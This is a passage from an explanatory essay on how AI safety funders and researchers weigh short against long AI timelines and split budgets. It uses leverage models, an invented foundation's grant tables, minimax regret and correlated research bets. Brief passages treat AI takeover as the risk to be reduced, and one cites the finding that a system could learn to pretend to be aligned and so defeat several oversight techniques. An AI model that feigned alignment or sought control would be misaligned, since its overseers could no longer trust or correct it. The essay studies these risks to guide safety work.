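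$$\frac{v_S}{v_L} = \frac{p_S}{p_L} \times \frac{n_S}{n_L} \times \frac{r_L}{r_S}$$

Here $n$ is how relevant today's work will turn out to be, and $r$ is the total work each problem will receive if it is the one people face. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute estimated the three ratios, and their median answers were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. The product is 3.3, so by these estimates extra work on the soon problem is about three times as valuable, even though the researchers thought it less than a quarter as likely to arise.

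In this model, work done today has no effect on how much other people do later. In Cotton-Barratt's other model, a field grows exponentially by building on what it already has. Adding 1% to the field now leaves it 1% larger at every later date, so the value of the work depends on the size of the field so far instead of the deadline. By the median estimate, the later problem had received three times as much work as the earlier one. That gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on the later problem about one and a half times as valuable.

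Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two models and took them as weak support for more work on early AI. The support does seem weak, since multiplying the lowest estimates of each ratio in the first model gives 0.12, while multiplying the highest gives 153. But the models do show that the dispute depends on whether a project mainly solves a problem directly or mainly brings in people who will solve it later.

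### The case for aiming at short timelines

Delaney's *What timelines to act on* lists the main considerations for and against favouring short timelines. One reason to favour them is that if AI arrives soon, few people will have had the chance to work on its safety, so each of them matters more. Another is that planners know more about the near-term setting, whereas people planning for 2045 have to guess which companies, training methods and politicians will be involved.

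The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt makes both points in a reply to Ord's *Broad Timelines*. He adds that people probably think more clearly about problems that are close and concrete. He also gives early AI a high probability, with about a 25% chance that AI research is fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. Given those odds, he might well focus on early futures even if leverage were the same in every future. Someone who thinks early AI is less likely could therefore accept everything he says about leverage and still reach a different conclusion.

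Greenblatt also argues that early futures are more dangerous and that most kinds of work do more good in dangerous worlds. Whether they do depends on how dangerous those worlds are. A common model has effort $x$ raise the chance of success $P$ along an S-shaped curve, $P = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. A little extra effort then raises $P$ at the rate $P(1-P)$, which is largest when $P$ is 50%. In an example with invented percentages, someone puts the chance of avoiding catastrophe at 60% if AI is early and 90% if it is late. The rates are 0.24 and 0.09, so effort does more in the early future. A pessimist who puts the chances at 5% and 30% gets rates of about 0.05 and 0.21, and should aim at the late one. Delaney includes both arguments, one under each heading, and Greenblatt says his own view is sensitive to his estimates of risk.

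Another reason to prepare for early AI is that people who do so will still have time to change direction if AI turns out to be late, while people who prepared for late AI can't make up the lost years if it comes early. Greenblatt expects work aimed at short timelines to transfer fairly well to long ones, and thinks the reverse is less often true. This looks right even for theory in the foundation's late future, where a ten-year programme that started in 2030 instead of 2027 would finish in 2040, five years before AI arrives. The delay would matter only if AI arrived between 2037 and 2040, which isn't among the foundation's three futures.

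Delaney finds the reasons for short timelines a bit stronger and suggests that people should perhaps focus on the 30th percentile of their timeline, the date with a 30% chance that AI arrives before it. In Kokotajlo's distribution, which Ord reproduces, that date is shortly after 2028. Under the earlier formula for choosing a completion date, aiming for the 30th percentile means treating finishing a year late as about 2.3 times as bad as finishing a year early. Delaney calls the suggestion very simplistic and says that in theory people should weigh their impact across every date.

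### The case for aiming at long timelines

Some valuable work can't be hurried because each step depends on the one before. Ord's examples include founding a research field, finishing a doctorate and rising through a government department. He and the philosopher Will MacAskill started Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to donate part of their income to effective charities. More than 10,000 people have since joined, and Ord says this gave him thousands of times the impact he would have had by donating alone. Ten years ago, when Allan Dafoe told him about "AI governance", Ord didn't know what the term meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners. These successes were picked in hindsight, so they show how much such projects can achieve but not how often they work.

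Ord uses the example of writing a book to show that a possible early deadline may reduce a project's expected value only a little. A book takes about five years to have a real impact, including the time to plan, write and publish it and find readers. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. If the book is worthless when transformative AI arrives first and keeps its full value otherwise, its expected value is 80% of what it would be with no deadline. If the chance were 50%, the book would still have half its value. Ord had held back from writing another book because he thought time was too short, and now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

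The 80% figure doesn't account for differences in leverage. Suppose the early fifth of futures has three times the leverage of the rest. Work that is as good as the book but takes effect at once is then worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 = 1.4, and the book is worth 0.8, so the book would have to be 1.75 times as good to match it. Without the extra leverage, it would only have to be 1.25 times as good. Ord allows for this and says that neglect can matter more than the chance of being too late. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it remains the best about half the time after these adjustments, because a person's best option is often several times better than the next.

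Levin (2026), in *Timelines to what?*, works through a similar choice with explicit weights. Someone can start a policy job immediately, or spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree that makes them 40% more effective from 2029 through 2036. Levin takes a rough estimate of when the important decisions about AI will be made from a conversation with Greenblatt, then multiplies each period's share of those decisions by a guess at leverage.

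| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | ⅓ | 13% |

With unweighted shares, the degree scores 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63 and starting at once scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60. With weighting, the degree loses by 61 to 87. Levin says the multipliers may be "totally wrong", because he adapted them from a 2024 internal survey that asked something slightly different. But starting at once still wins if leverage before 2029 is more than 1.2 times what it is from 2029 to 2036, far less than the assumed multiplier of 3. The assumed benefit of the degree matters just as much. If the degree doubled someone's effectiveness, the two choices would tie even with a multiplier of 3.

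Resources also grow. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Mia Taylor and MacAskill, estimates that the effective altruism community, which supplies much of the field's money and staff, has grown by 10 to 25% a year. At those rates a community would be 2 to 6 times larger after eight years and 6 to 56 times larger after eighteen. If returns diminish as Cotton-Barratt assumes, though, growth makes each additional grant less valuable. A grant that grows at the same rate as the rest of the field remains the same share of it and has the same expected effect.

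Better understanding is a stronger reason to expect more from late futures, since researchers have only recently analysed some dangers in depth, including coups carried out with AI. One answer to *What considerations influence whether I have more influence*, which Kokotajlo asked on the forum LessWrong in 2020, suggests that this advantage may roughly cancel out. People will know more by the time a late AI arrives, but they also start further from understanding it. Another answer suggests that neglect may return in very long timelines, if progress stalls and people stop thinking about AI or dismiss the early warnings as false alarms. The foundation's late future includes a ten-year stall, so its board can't assume that many others will be working on the problem in 2045.

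Delaney adds that many people in AI safety are young and will have more influence later. Planning for long timelines also looks more worthwhile to anyone who thinks the current American administration is unusually unlikely to listen to arguments for regulation.

### How much there is to save

So far leverage has meant how much an effort lowers the danger. Forethought argues that leverage also depends on how good the future would be if people avoided the danger. Let $P$ be the probability of avoiding AI takeover (AI systems seizing control from humanity), and let $K$ be the value of the future without a takeover, on a scale where 1 is the best achievable. If a takeover leaves nothing of value, the expected value of the future is $P \times K$. Research that prevents takeover raises $P$, and its benefit is the rise in $P$ times $K$. Work that improves the future without affecting the chance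 of takeover, such as preventing coups, raises $K$, and its benefit is the rise in $K$ times $P$.

Taylor and MacAskill think that $P$ is higher when AI arrives later, because more people will have worked on safety by then and because progress will probably be slower once research is automated. They can't tell whether work on $K$ achieves more if AI arrives early or late, so they tentatively recommend that people who do this work focus on futures around 2045. Greenblatt considers this the best argument against his own position, but he doubts that a large share of the work should go to improving $K$, or that such work achieves more if AI arrives late.

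To estimate how $K$ varies for work on preventing takeover, Taylor and MacAskill considered three dates for the full automation of AI research: the ends of 2027, 2035 and 2045. They each estimated four probabilities per date and multiplied them. Each of the four is conditional on things having gone well in the table rows above it. The table gives Taylor's estimates before the slash and MacAskill's after it.

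| Condition for a very good future | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as war or an engineered pandemic | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values have power | 57% / 16.0% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| They reflect well and can bargain with people who have other values | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
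| Value of the future without AI takeover | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

Taylor's printed factors for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14, but the order of the dates stays the same.

To estimate the risk of concentrated power in 2027, she gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive lead over every other country and China a 10% chance. She puts the chance of a coup at about 22% if the United States leads, and the chance of extreme concentration at about 50% if China leads. The overall risk is then 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50, or about 24%, which leaves a 76% chance of avoiding concentrated power. In her estimates for 2035, the American coup risk falls to 10%, but China's chance of a decisive lead rises to 30%, so the overall risk falls by only a few points.

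Taylor's and MacAskill's estimates differ by a factor of three to five, mostly because MacAskill sets a much higher bar for good enough values. The gap hardly matters when comparing dates, because only the ratio between each author's own estimates counts. On Taylor's estimates, a future with AI in 2035 is worth 0.27 / 0.21 = 1.29 times as much as one with AI in 2027. If the two dates are equally likely, someone trying to prevent takeover should focus on 2027 only if they can reduce the risk by at least 29% more there than in 2035, for example by 1.3 percentage points instead of 1. MacAskill's ratio is 1.54, which raises the threshold to 54%.

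The ratios depend on uncertain estimates. Taylor calls her estimates for other catastrophes, values and reflection "illegible guesses", and MacAskill says he is particularly unsure of his for reflection. If the last two conditions were equally likely in 2027 and 2035, Taylor's advantage for 2035 would shrink from 29% to about 4%, and MacAskill's from 54% to about 6%. Forethought warns that a slightly different model, or estimates made on another day, could easily make 2027 the most valuable date. The authors initially expected longer timelines to be best, and changed their minds largely because of China. They consider the idea of including $K$ more important than their numbers, which seems the right way to read the note.

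### The foundation's calculation

The invented foundation can still use the numbers to see how the calculation works. Its early, middle and late futures roughly match Forethought's three dates, so the staff borrow Taylor's values. They guess that the budget could cut the risk of takeover by 1.5 percentage points in the early future, 1.0 in the middle one and 0.8 in the late one. They multiply each reduction by the value of that future to get its leverage, then multiply the leverage by the future's probability to get its claim. The early-leaning board member assigns the three futures probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a new adviser assigns them 0.25, 0.40 and 0.35.

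| Future | Risk reduction (points) | Value | Leverage | Claim, adviser | Claim, early-leaning member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1.5 | 0.21 | 0.315 | 0.079 | 0.158 |
| Middle | 1.0 | 0.27 | 0.270 | 0.108 | 0.081 |
| Late | 0.8 | 0.14 | 0.112 | 0.039 | 0.022 |

The early future has the highest leverage, but the middle one ranks first for the adviser, who considers it more likely. The early future ranks first for anyone who thinks it is at least 86% as likely as the middle one (0.270 / 0.315). With MacAskill's values, it would have to be about 3% more likely than the middle one. The adviser and the board member are both far enough from these thresholds that using another author's values wouldn't change which future either puts first. They would therefore do better to discuss the dates than the value of the future.

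The late future looks weak in both columns, partly because the calculation counts only takeover. Grants that improve the future in other ways would need a separate line and an estimate of how much they could raise $K$. The table ranks the futures but doesn't show how much of the budget each should get.

### Why researchers and funders can disagree

Two people with identical timelines can rank the futures differently because they have different things to offer. Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately could plausibly achieve the extra 30 to 50% in risk reduction that would justify aiming at short timelines, where skilled people are in short supply. Money is harder to use quickly because new organisations need time to hire and train staff, and Forethought doubts that the field could usefully absorb tens of billions of dollars before an early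 deadline. Funders therefore probably have more leverage closer to 2035. They might also get a long period in which they could pay for capable AI researchers still under human control, and money could buy far more of those than of human experts.

Suppose an experienced researcher could reduce risk by 1.5 units in the early future and 1.0 in the middle one, while a funder could reduce it by 1.1 and 1.0. Using Taylor's values, the researcher's leverage is 0.315 in the early future and 0.270 in the middle one, and the funder's is 0.231 and 0.270. If both futures are equally likely, the researcher should aim at the early one and the funder at the middle one.

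This is a problem for the foundation, because its guess of 1.5 points is what one would expect from a researcher. Also, Taylor and MacAskill wrote in January 2026, nearly two years before the end of 2027, while a grant that starts in January 2027 has less than twelve months. The same future can become more likely while offering less leverage, at least for people who contribute money.

### When the argument suits the person making it

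Delaney gives four reasons to aim at short timelines and five to aim at long ones, but nobody has measured how much any of them matters. A team that tests present models can cite neglect as a reason to aim at short timelines, and a theory group can cite work that has to happen in sequence as a reason to aim at long ones, without either saying anything false. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* (2026) argues that bias has more influence where there is less direct evidence, as in predicting the effects of AI. That would apply to estimates of leverage, which have hardly any direct evidence behind them.

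Cotton-Barratt saw possible biases in both directions. People like close, concrete problems, which could draw too many of them to prepare for AI arriving early. But they also fear looking silly, and someone who prepares for an unlikely early arrival will probably seem, twenty years later, to have wasted their career. In 2015 he guessed that this fear was the stronger bias. That may no longer be true, since Ord observes that the community now makes many more pleas for work on very short timelines than on long ones.

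A commenter under *Broad Timelines* describes a more serious misuse, in which Anthropic and others reason that powerful AI could come soon, so they should get to the forefront and make it safe, and then they push the forefront forward. Whether or not that is fair to Anthropic, the formula has a gap, because multiplying probability by leverage assumes that the work doesn't change the probabilities. Suppose a project moved one percentage point of probability from the middle future to the early one. Using Taylor's values and assuming an 80% chance of avoiding takeover in both futures, it would lose about 0.05 on the foundation's scale, nearly a third of the 0.158 that the early-leaning member hoped to gain.

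The foundation could make these arguments harder to slant by asking every applicant to estimate its risk reduction in all three futures before learning the board's probabilities. A group that wants money for the early future would then have to claim at least 29% more risk reduction there than in the middle one, or argue that the early future is likelier, and a rival group could challenge either claim. If every applicant reports the most leverage in the future that suits its existing work, some of those estimates may be honest, since a team that has tested models for years can do more with models like today's. To help tell whether an estimate reflects skill or habit, the board could ask each applicant what a newly formed group with the same money should do.

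## Dividing a budget between futures

A funder can rank futures by multiplying each one's probability by its leverage, but the ranking doesn't show whether the top future should get the whole budget or only slightly more than the next one. That depends mostly on how quickly extra money loses its effect.

### Diminishing returns

Suppose a funder can prepare for an early future, which has a probability of 0.3, or a late one, which has a probability of 0.5. In the remaining 0.2, nothing the funder could pay for would help. Spending the whole budget on early work would do 10 units of good in the early future, and spending it all on late work would do 8 units in the late future. Each kind of work is useless in the other future.

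Let $x$ be the share of the budget that goes to early work. If returns are constant, meaning that every dollar achieves as much as the one before it, the expected value is

$$0.3 \times 10x + 0.5 \times 8(1-x) = 3x + 4(1-x)$$

If returns are constant, moving a dollar from early work to late work always raises this total, so the funder maximizes expected value by spending everything on late work. That would leave the funder completely unprepared for a future with a 30% chance of happening.

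Returns usually diminish in practice, because a funder picks the best applications first and good researchers are scarce. Suppose that results grow with the square root of the money, so that a project needs four times the money to achieve twice as much. The funder now wants to maximise $3\sqrt{x} + 4\sqrt{1-x}$. At the best division, the last dollar does as much good on one side as on the other, since otherwise it would pay to move a dollar across. This gives

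$$\frac{3}{\sqrt{x}} = \frac{4}{\sqrt{1-x}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{x}{1-x} = \frac{9}{16}$$

and early work gets 36% of the budget. If results grow with the logarithm of the money, as in Cotton-Barratt's first model, each doubling adds the same amount. The shares are then in the ratio 3 to 4, so early work gets 43%. (The logarithm can't be right for very small sums, because it makes a line of work with no money infinitely bad.)

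| How results grow with money | Early work | Late work |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion (constant returns) | 0% | 100% |
| Money to the power 0.9 | 5% | 95% |
| Money to the power 0.8 | 19% | 81% |
| Square root | 36% | 64% |
| Logarithm | 43% | 57% |

Splitting the budget matters more than finding the exact split. With square-root returns, the best division scores 5.00, an equal one scores 4.95 and spending everything on late work scores 4.00. A funder who knows only that returns diminish quite fast can therefore choose a rough split and lose very little.

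Diminishing returns also make a plan less sensitive to changes in the forecast. If the probability of the late future stays at 0.5 while that of the early one rises from 0.39 to 0.41, the whole budget moves from late work to early work under constant returns, but under square-root returns the share for early work rises only from 49% to 51%. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved by about two years during 2026, so a funder who assumed constant returns might have had to rebuild its whole programme more than once.

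Whether to split a budget also depends on the funder's size. Returns diminish with the total money a line of work receives from all donors, and a small gift barely changes that total. *The one charity theorem* gives a short proof that a small donor should almost always choose one recipient, because any smooth curve is almost straight over a small enough range, so the donor faces nearly constant returns. *Philanthropic diversification* traces the basic argument to Steven Landsburg, who argued in 1997 that if the first dollar does the most good at a particular charity, the second probably does too. The exceptions are very large gifts and very small charities.

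Suppose returns are logarithmic and other funders have already put two units into early work and four into late work. Our funder has one unit. An extra dollar is worth 3/2 in early work and 4/4 in late work, so the funder should spend everything on early work, although it gave all its money to late work in the constant-returns case. This brings the field's totals to three and four, which is the ideal ratio, even though this funder did not split its own budget.

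Giving What We Can's *Should you only donate to one charity* draws the same distinction for gifts to fight poverty. The world needs many approaches because some will fail, and each donor should take this into account when choosing where to give. But this doesn't mean each donor should split their own gifts across the same mix.

Ord likewise treats each person's work as a contribution to humanity's portfolio. In *Broad Timelines*, he recommends hedging against early AI by giving short timelines somewhat more effort than their probability would justify, because people will be least prepared if AI comes early. He strongly urges governments, academics and civil society to hedge more in this way. He thinks the people already working on AI safety are hedging strongly and may even have gone beyond hedging to betting on an early arrival, but he isn't sure because it is hard to know what everyone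 is working on. Our funder faces the same difficulty, since late work would have been the right choice if the other funders had put three units into each kind of work instead of two and four.

### Splitting to limit regret

Minimax regret can call for a split even when returns are constant. The invented foundation's earlier table gave urgent work payoffs of 10, 5 and 2 in the early, middle and late futures, and work on foundations 1, 7 and 12. If the board had to choose a single option, the smallest largest regret it could achieve was 7, with the three-to-five-year projects. Now let it put a share $u$ of the money into urgent work and the rest into foundations, and assume that payoffs are proportional to money. The regrets are

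$$\text{early: } 9(1-u), \qquad \text{middle: } 2u, \qquad \text{late: } 10u$$

Spending more on urgent work lowers the regret in the early future and raises it in the late one. The larger of these two regrets is minimized when they are equal, at $u = 9/19$, which puts about 47% of the budget in urgent work and 53% in foundations. The largest regret is then 90/19, or about 4.7, and the payoffs are about 5.3, 6.1 and 7.3.

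Adding some of the projects or general capacity to this mixture would raise the largest regret. So although the rule picked the projects as the best single option, they get no money once the board can split the budget. The projects were a compromise within one grant, but combining urgent work with foundations is a better compromise.

Using their own probabilities, both board members expect less from the mixture than from their favourite project. The early-leaning member gives the mixture an expected value of 5.9, 1.0 below urgent work. Her late-leaning colleague gives it 6.4, 1.4 below foundations. Both might accept this, since the larger of the two losses was 1.7 when only the individual projects were considered.

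Minimax regret is still sensitive to options that nobody wants, even when the budget can be split. Suppose the board adds the crash programme to its options, and this programme scores 12 points in the early future and none in the others. Under the rule, the board would then put about 48% of the money into the crash programme, 52% into foundations and nothing into urgent work. A board would probably not want this split, because compared with the best mixture of urgent work and foundations, it gains 0.05 points in the early and late futures but loses 2.2 in the middle one.

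Charles Manski has done the most to develop this use of minimax regret. *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (Manski 2009) uses as its main example an imaginary disease, x-pox, that infects everybody and kills all who go without effective treatment. One of two treatments works, but nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. A health agency that gives everyone the same treatment saves the whole population or nobody. If it gives each treatment to half the people, exactly half survive. When the two treatments are equally likely to work, splitting the population removes the risk of losing everyone and leaves the expected number of survivors unchanged. Manski still thinks one can reasonably argue for either choice.

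He also gives a formula for dividing people between a familiar policy and a new one. Let $W$ be the known result of the familiar policy, and let the new policy's result lie somewhere between $L$ and $U$. If the new policy turns out to be better, the regret is at most $U - W$ for each person who didn't get it. If it turns out to be worse, the regret is at most $W - L$ for each person who did. The largest regret is smallest when the share of people under the new policy is

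$$\frac{U - W}{U - L}$$

If the foundation had only two options, capacity, which always returns 4, and foundations, which return between 1 and 12, the formula would put (12 − 4)/(12 − 1), or 73%, into foundations. The calculation uses no probabilities, so a board that can't agree on them can still use it. But the result depends heavily on the most optimistic estimate anyone gives. If the staff thought foundations might return as much as 20, the share would rise to 84%, even if they considered that almost impossible.

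A split can also produce evidence. If x-pox came in two waves, the agency would learn from the first which treatment works and could then save everyone in the second. Manski gives a more realistic example, a summer programme that prepares pupils for high school. Under the usual curriculum, pupils complete an average of 2.7 of the four high school grades. The programme's average could initially be anywhere from 0 to 4, so the formula assigns it 32.5% of pupils. After a year, 90% of the programme's pupils have completed the first grade, which narrows the range to between 0.9 and 3.9 and raises the share to 40%. The share then rises to 50% and later to 70%. In the fourth year, the programme's average turns out to be 3.1, which is higher than the usual 2.7, so all new pupils join it.

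The foundation would learn much more slowly. Urgent work gives results within a year, but foundational work takes about ten, so for most of that time the board would see evidence about only one side of its split. A catastrophe caused by AI could also affect everybody, including the people a successful project was meant to protect, whereas in the school example one pupil can do well while another does badly. Manski recognises this limit in climate policy, where a government can regulate some emitters more strictly than others but everyone lives with the same climate.

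### What carries over from finance

People who recommend dividing a research budget often compare it to an investment portfolio. In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz worked out how the risk of a portfolio depends on the way its investments move together. Suppose two shares have the same average return, the same variance $\sigma^2$ (a measure of how widely the return swings) and a correlation of $\rho$. An investor who puts half the money into each gets the same average return, but the variance becomes

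$$\frac{\sigma^2(1+\rho)}{2}$$

If the shares move independently, their correlation $\rho$ is 0 and the variance halves. If they always rise and fall together, $\rho$ is 1 and buying both doesn't reduce the variance.

For a research funder, the value of a project depends on what else is in the portfolio. Krakovna (2017) applied this idea to AI safety in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*. She observed that research groups made different assumptions about, for instance, how closely future AI would resemble present systems, and argued that a project is worthwhile if it helps cover the range of reasonable assumptions. She thought the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's work, though controversial, was quite useful to the field because no other group was exploring the same combination of assumptions. She also listed neglected assumptions, such as that AI would be built from many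 separately trained parts.

Much of the rest of portfolio theory does not carry over to funding. Investors dislike swings in value because losing half their savings hurts more than gaining the same amount helps, but it isn't obvious that a funder should feel this way about good done for others. Investors can estimate correlations from years of prices. A funder has no such record for a ten-year research programme that runs only once. A grant may also decide whether a project happens, while an ordinary investor's purchase doesn't change how well a company performs. If two projects solve the same problem, the second solution may add little, but two shares that double are twice as good as one.

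### Research bets that fail together

The last difference matters most when a funder needs only one success. Suppose the foundation can put all its money into one research bet and have a 30% chance of a solution, or put half into each of two bets that would each have a 20% chance. If the bets are independent, both fail with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the chance of at least one success is 36%. If the bets always succeed or fail together, it is only 20%. In between, with correlation $\rho$, it is

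$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 0.36 - 0.16\rho$$

Splitting is better as long as $\rho$ is below 0.375. When $\rho$ equals 0.375, both bets succeed 10% of the time, so if one works, the other has a 50% chance of working too. Rather than estimate a correlation, a grant officer can answer an easier question: if the first approach worked, would the second have more or less than a 50% chance of working?

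In this example, the gain from splitting depends on diminishing returns as well as independence, since half the money buys two thirds of the chance of success. If it bought only half the chance, or 15%, two independent bets would have a 1 − 0.85² = 27.75% chance of at least one success. That is less than the 30% from a single bet, because both bets would sometimes succeed. If the foundation valued a second success as much as the first, expected value would depend only on the sum of the two chances, so correlation would not affect it.

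In AI safety, bets can fail together for reasons that their descriptions don't mention. Two teams may depend on the same funder or on access to the same company's models, so that one decision ends both projects. They may share blind spots because they hired from the same training programme. They may also share a technical assumption. For example, the foundation's urgent work and its three-to-five-year projects, though different on the surface, both lose much of their value if a new way of building AI replaces the present one.

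*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines the technical assumptions shared by seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended, asking which of seven conditions could defeat each one. The cheapest techniques share the most weaknesses. Training on human ratings, training on ratings from another AI, and having a weaker overseer train a stronger system are all vulnerable to five of the conditions. One is that a system learns early on to pretend to be aligned, and another is that checking its work is not much easier than doing it. Six of the seven techniques could fail if a system behaves well in training but generalises from it in a dangerous way.

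By contrast, AI debate and representation engineering complement each other because they have different weaknesses. In AI debate, systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find and change the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. According to Dung and Mai's table, dangerous generalisation is the only condition under which both fail. They think funders should often prefer a technique that fails under different conditions from the others to a more reliable one that fails when the others do. They based their ratings on argument and a reading of the literature rather than on measured failures, and they call the analysis exploratory. Nobody knows yet whether debate works in practice, either alone or combined with representation engineering.

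The importance of correlation depends on whether the funder is buying long shots or safeguards. Dung and Mai imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, and once in ten if they are perfectly correlated. Even if just one condition, with a 5% probability, defeats every safeguard, the whole set fails at least once in twenty cases, however many safeguards the developer adds.

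Long shots are less sensitive to shared causes because they usually fail anyway. Suppose the foundation's two 20% bets need the same company's models, and both fail if the company withdraws access. If the risk of withdrawal is 20% and each bet still has a 20% chance overall, the chance of at least one success falls only from 36% to 35%. Splitting keeps its advantage over the single bet until the risk of withdrawal reaches 60%.

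### Whether an altruist should hedge

Splitting a budget appeals to funders largely because it lowers the chance that they achieve nothing. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue that somebody who cares only about how good the world is should not want to reduce that chance for its own sake. In one of their examples, Mustafa has $1,000 to give to two health charities. He thinks each has a 50% chance of doing no net good in the long run and that one is slightly better on average. Dividing the money might cut the chance that it does no good from 50% to 25%. But it would also do slightly less good on average, and that loss would fall on the people he wants to help.

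Avoiding risk in how the world turns out is different from avoiding risk in how much one contributes. Greaves and colleagues illustrate this with a coin toss. If the agent does nothing, the world is worth 10 on heads and 0 on tails. Option A adds 10 either way, for a total of 20 on heads or 10 on tails. Option B adds nothing on heads and slightly more than 20 on tails, for a total of 10 or slightly more than 20. B is better for the world, because both options give an even chance of 10 or at least 20, and B's higher total is slightly larger. But someone who dislikes risk in the difference they make can prefer A, because it guarantees a contribution of 10.

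When several people think this way, their combined result can be worse. Rio and Renzo can each save two people for certain while causing a small harm, or take a gamble that saves four people or none. The gambles are linked so that exactly one succeeds. If both gamble, four people are sure to live and there is no harm. If each wants to be certain of having saved somebody, both choose the safe option, and four people still live but the harm happens twice. Greaves and colleagues construct a similar case for people who dislike unclear probabilities, which is closer to the foundation's position.

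Someone who is cautious about the state of the world may not want to split a budget at all. In another of their examples, Catalina can build relationships with either of two parties before an election, and will later be able to improve the winner's policies. Building ties with both guarantees her some influence. But if she is worried about how badly things could go, she should tend to concentrate on the party that would govern worse, since her influence would be most needed there. Ord's hedge against early AI similarly favours the future in which people are least prepared.

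Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, also rejects risk aversion in choices made for other people, though he accepts that donors may have other reasons to give to several charities in realistic cases. Buchak (2023) disagrees in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, arguing that risk aversion and a dislike of unclear probabilities can each be a good reason to divide a gift, even for a donor who wants to do the most good.

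Suppose a donor gives everything to one charity, which does 2 or 4 units of good with equal probability. If the donor instead splits the money evenly between two such charities whose results are independent, the total is 2, 3 or 4 with probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼. The average is 3 in both cases. A risk-avoiding donor counts the guaranteed 2 in full but gives less weight to each possible gain above it, for instance by squaring the probability of reaching it. The single charity then scores 2 + 0.5² × 2 = 2.5. The split has a ¾ chance of reaching at least 3 and a ¼ chance of reaching 4, so it scores 2 + 0.75² + 0.25² ≈ 2.6.

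This calculation treats the rest of the world as certain. That may be reasonable for a gift that helps a village whose other prospects are known, but it is much less reasonable for the foundation, whose grants add little to a future that could go extremely well or extremely badly. Dividing the grants hardly changes the range of possible outcomes for the world, so a board that wants to avoid risk in the world as a whole has little reason to divide them.

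Others try to repair the wish to make a difference. *Better difference-making views* proposes versions that are said to avoid these problems, for example by comparing the range of possible outcomes without matching them event by event, or by no longer treating "do nothing" as the special baseline. One could also admit that people want their own lives to be meaningful, and that being sure of having helped somebody is part of this. Greaves and colleagues find that hard to reconcile with the original motive. If the meaning was supposed to come from caring about others, it is odd to seek it in a way that leaves others worse off.

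The objection seems right about hedging for its own sake, and it also casts doubt on splitting a budget to reduce regret. Regret measures how far a funder's choice falls short of what that funder could have achieved, so minimising it is uncomfortably close to caring about one's own record. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord, who favours hedging, lists choosing a plan to minimise regret rather than maximise impact among the common mistakes about timelines. The foundation can still defend its 47–53 split as a compromise between board members who assign different probabilities to the futures. But diminishing returns are a stronger reason to divide a budget, and the objection doesn't apply to them because in that case the split does more good on average.

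### Shares that are too small, and hedges that conflict

A formula for dividing money can produce shares too small to be useful. With square-root returns, each future's share is proportional to the square of its claim (its probability multiplied by its leverage). Using the claims from the previous section, the new adviser would give the early, middle and late futures 32%, 60% and 8% of the budget, while the early-leaning member would give them 78%, 21% and 2%. If the foundation had $10 million a year, the early-leaning member's share for the late future would be about $160,000. That might pay for one researcher, but it would not be enough to build a group that could sustain a ten-year theory programme.

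Manski's case for fractional shares in *Adaptive partial policy innovation* (2008) assumes that there are no large fixed costs. In the example at the start of this section, suppose each line of work uses up a fraction $k$ of the budget in set-up costs. A funder who pays for both lines gets $5\sqrt{1-2k}$, and one who pays only for late work gets $4\sqrt{1-k}$. Splitting remains better until $k$ reaches about 26%, so the case for it is fairly robust when the claims are as close as 3 and 4. If they were 1 and 4, a set-up cost of less than 6% of the budget would make splitting worse. Small hedges against unlikely futures are therefore the most likely to be wasted, and the funder should either increase them to a workable size or drop them.

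Hedges can also work against each other. The foundation might pay for tests inside AI companies in case AI arrives early, and for a public campaign to halt those companies' work so that it arrives late. If the campaign makes the companies distrust the foundation, the testers may lose their access. Or one grant might encourage companies to publish model weights so that outsiders can study them, while another relies on companies being able to restrict dangerous capabilities. Each grant may look sensible in the future it was designed for, so a board that reviews them one at a time could miss the conflict.

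A little conflict between bets can cancel the benefit of splitting. The foundation gained six percentage points by dividing its money between two independent research bets. If the bets interfered with each other enough to lower each one's chance of success from 20% to about 16%, that gain would disappear.

A commenter under *Broad Timelines* expects work aimed at short timelines to generally do little damage if AI arrives late. That seems plausible for testing a company's models, but less so for helping the company reach the frontier first.

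Spending on one future can also help in another. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* gives the example of researchers who gather to work on short timelines and can move on to other problems if AI takes longer. Funding them provides some protection if AI arrives late, without a separate share of the budget. But it can't replace long-term work that has to start now.

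## Coordinating people who expect different futures

The invented foundation can divide its own budget, but it can't direct the rest of the AI safety field, which has no single budget or forecast. The field can still be robust in two ways. Its members can divide the work so that somebody is preparing for each important future, and people with opposed forecasts can agree on steps that make sense to all of them.

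### Why some people should work on the weaker approach

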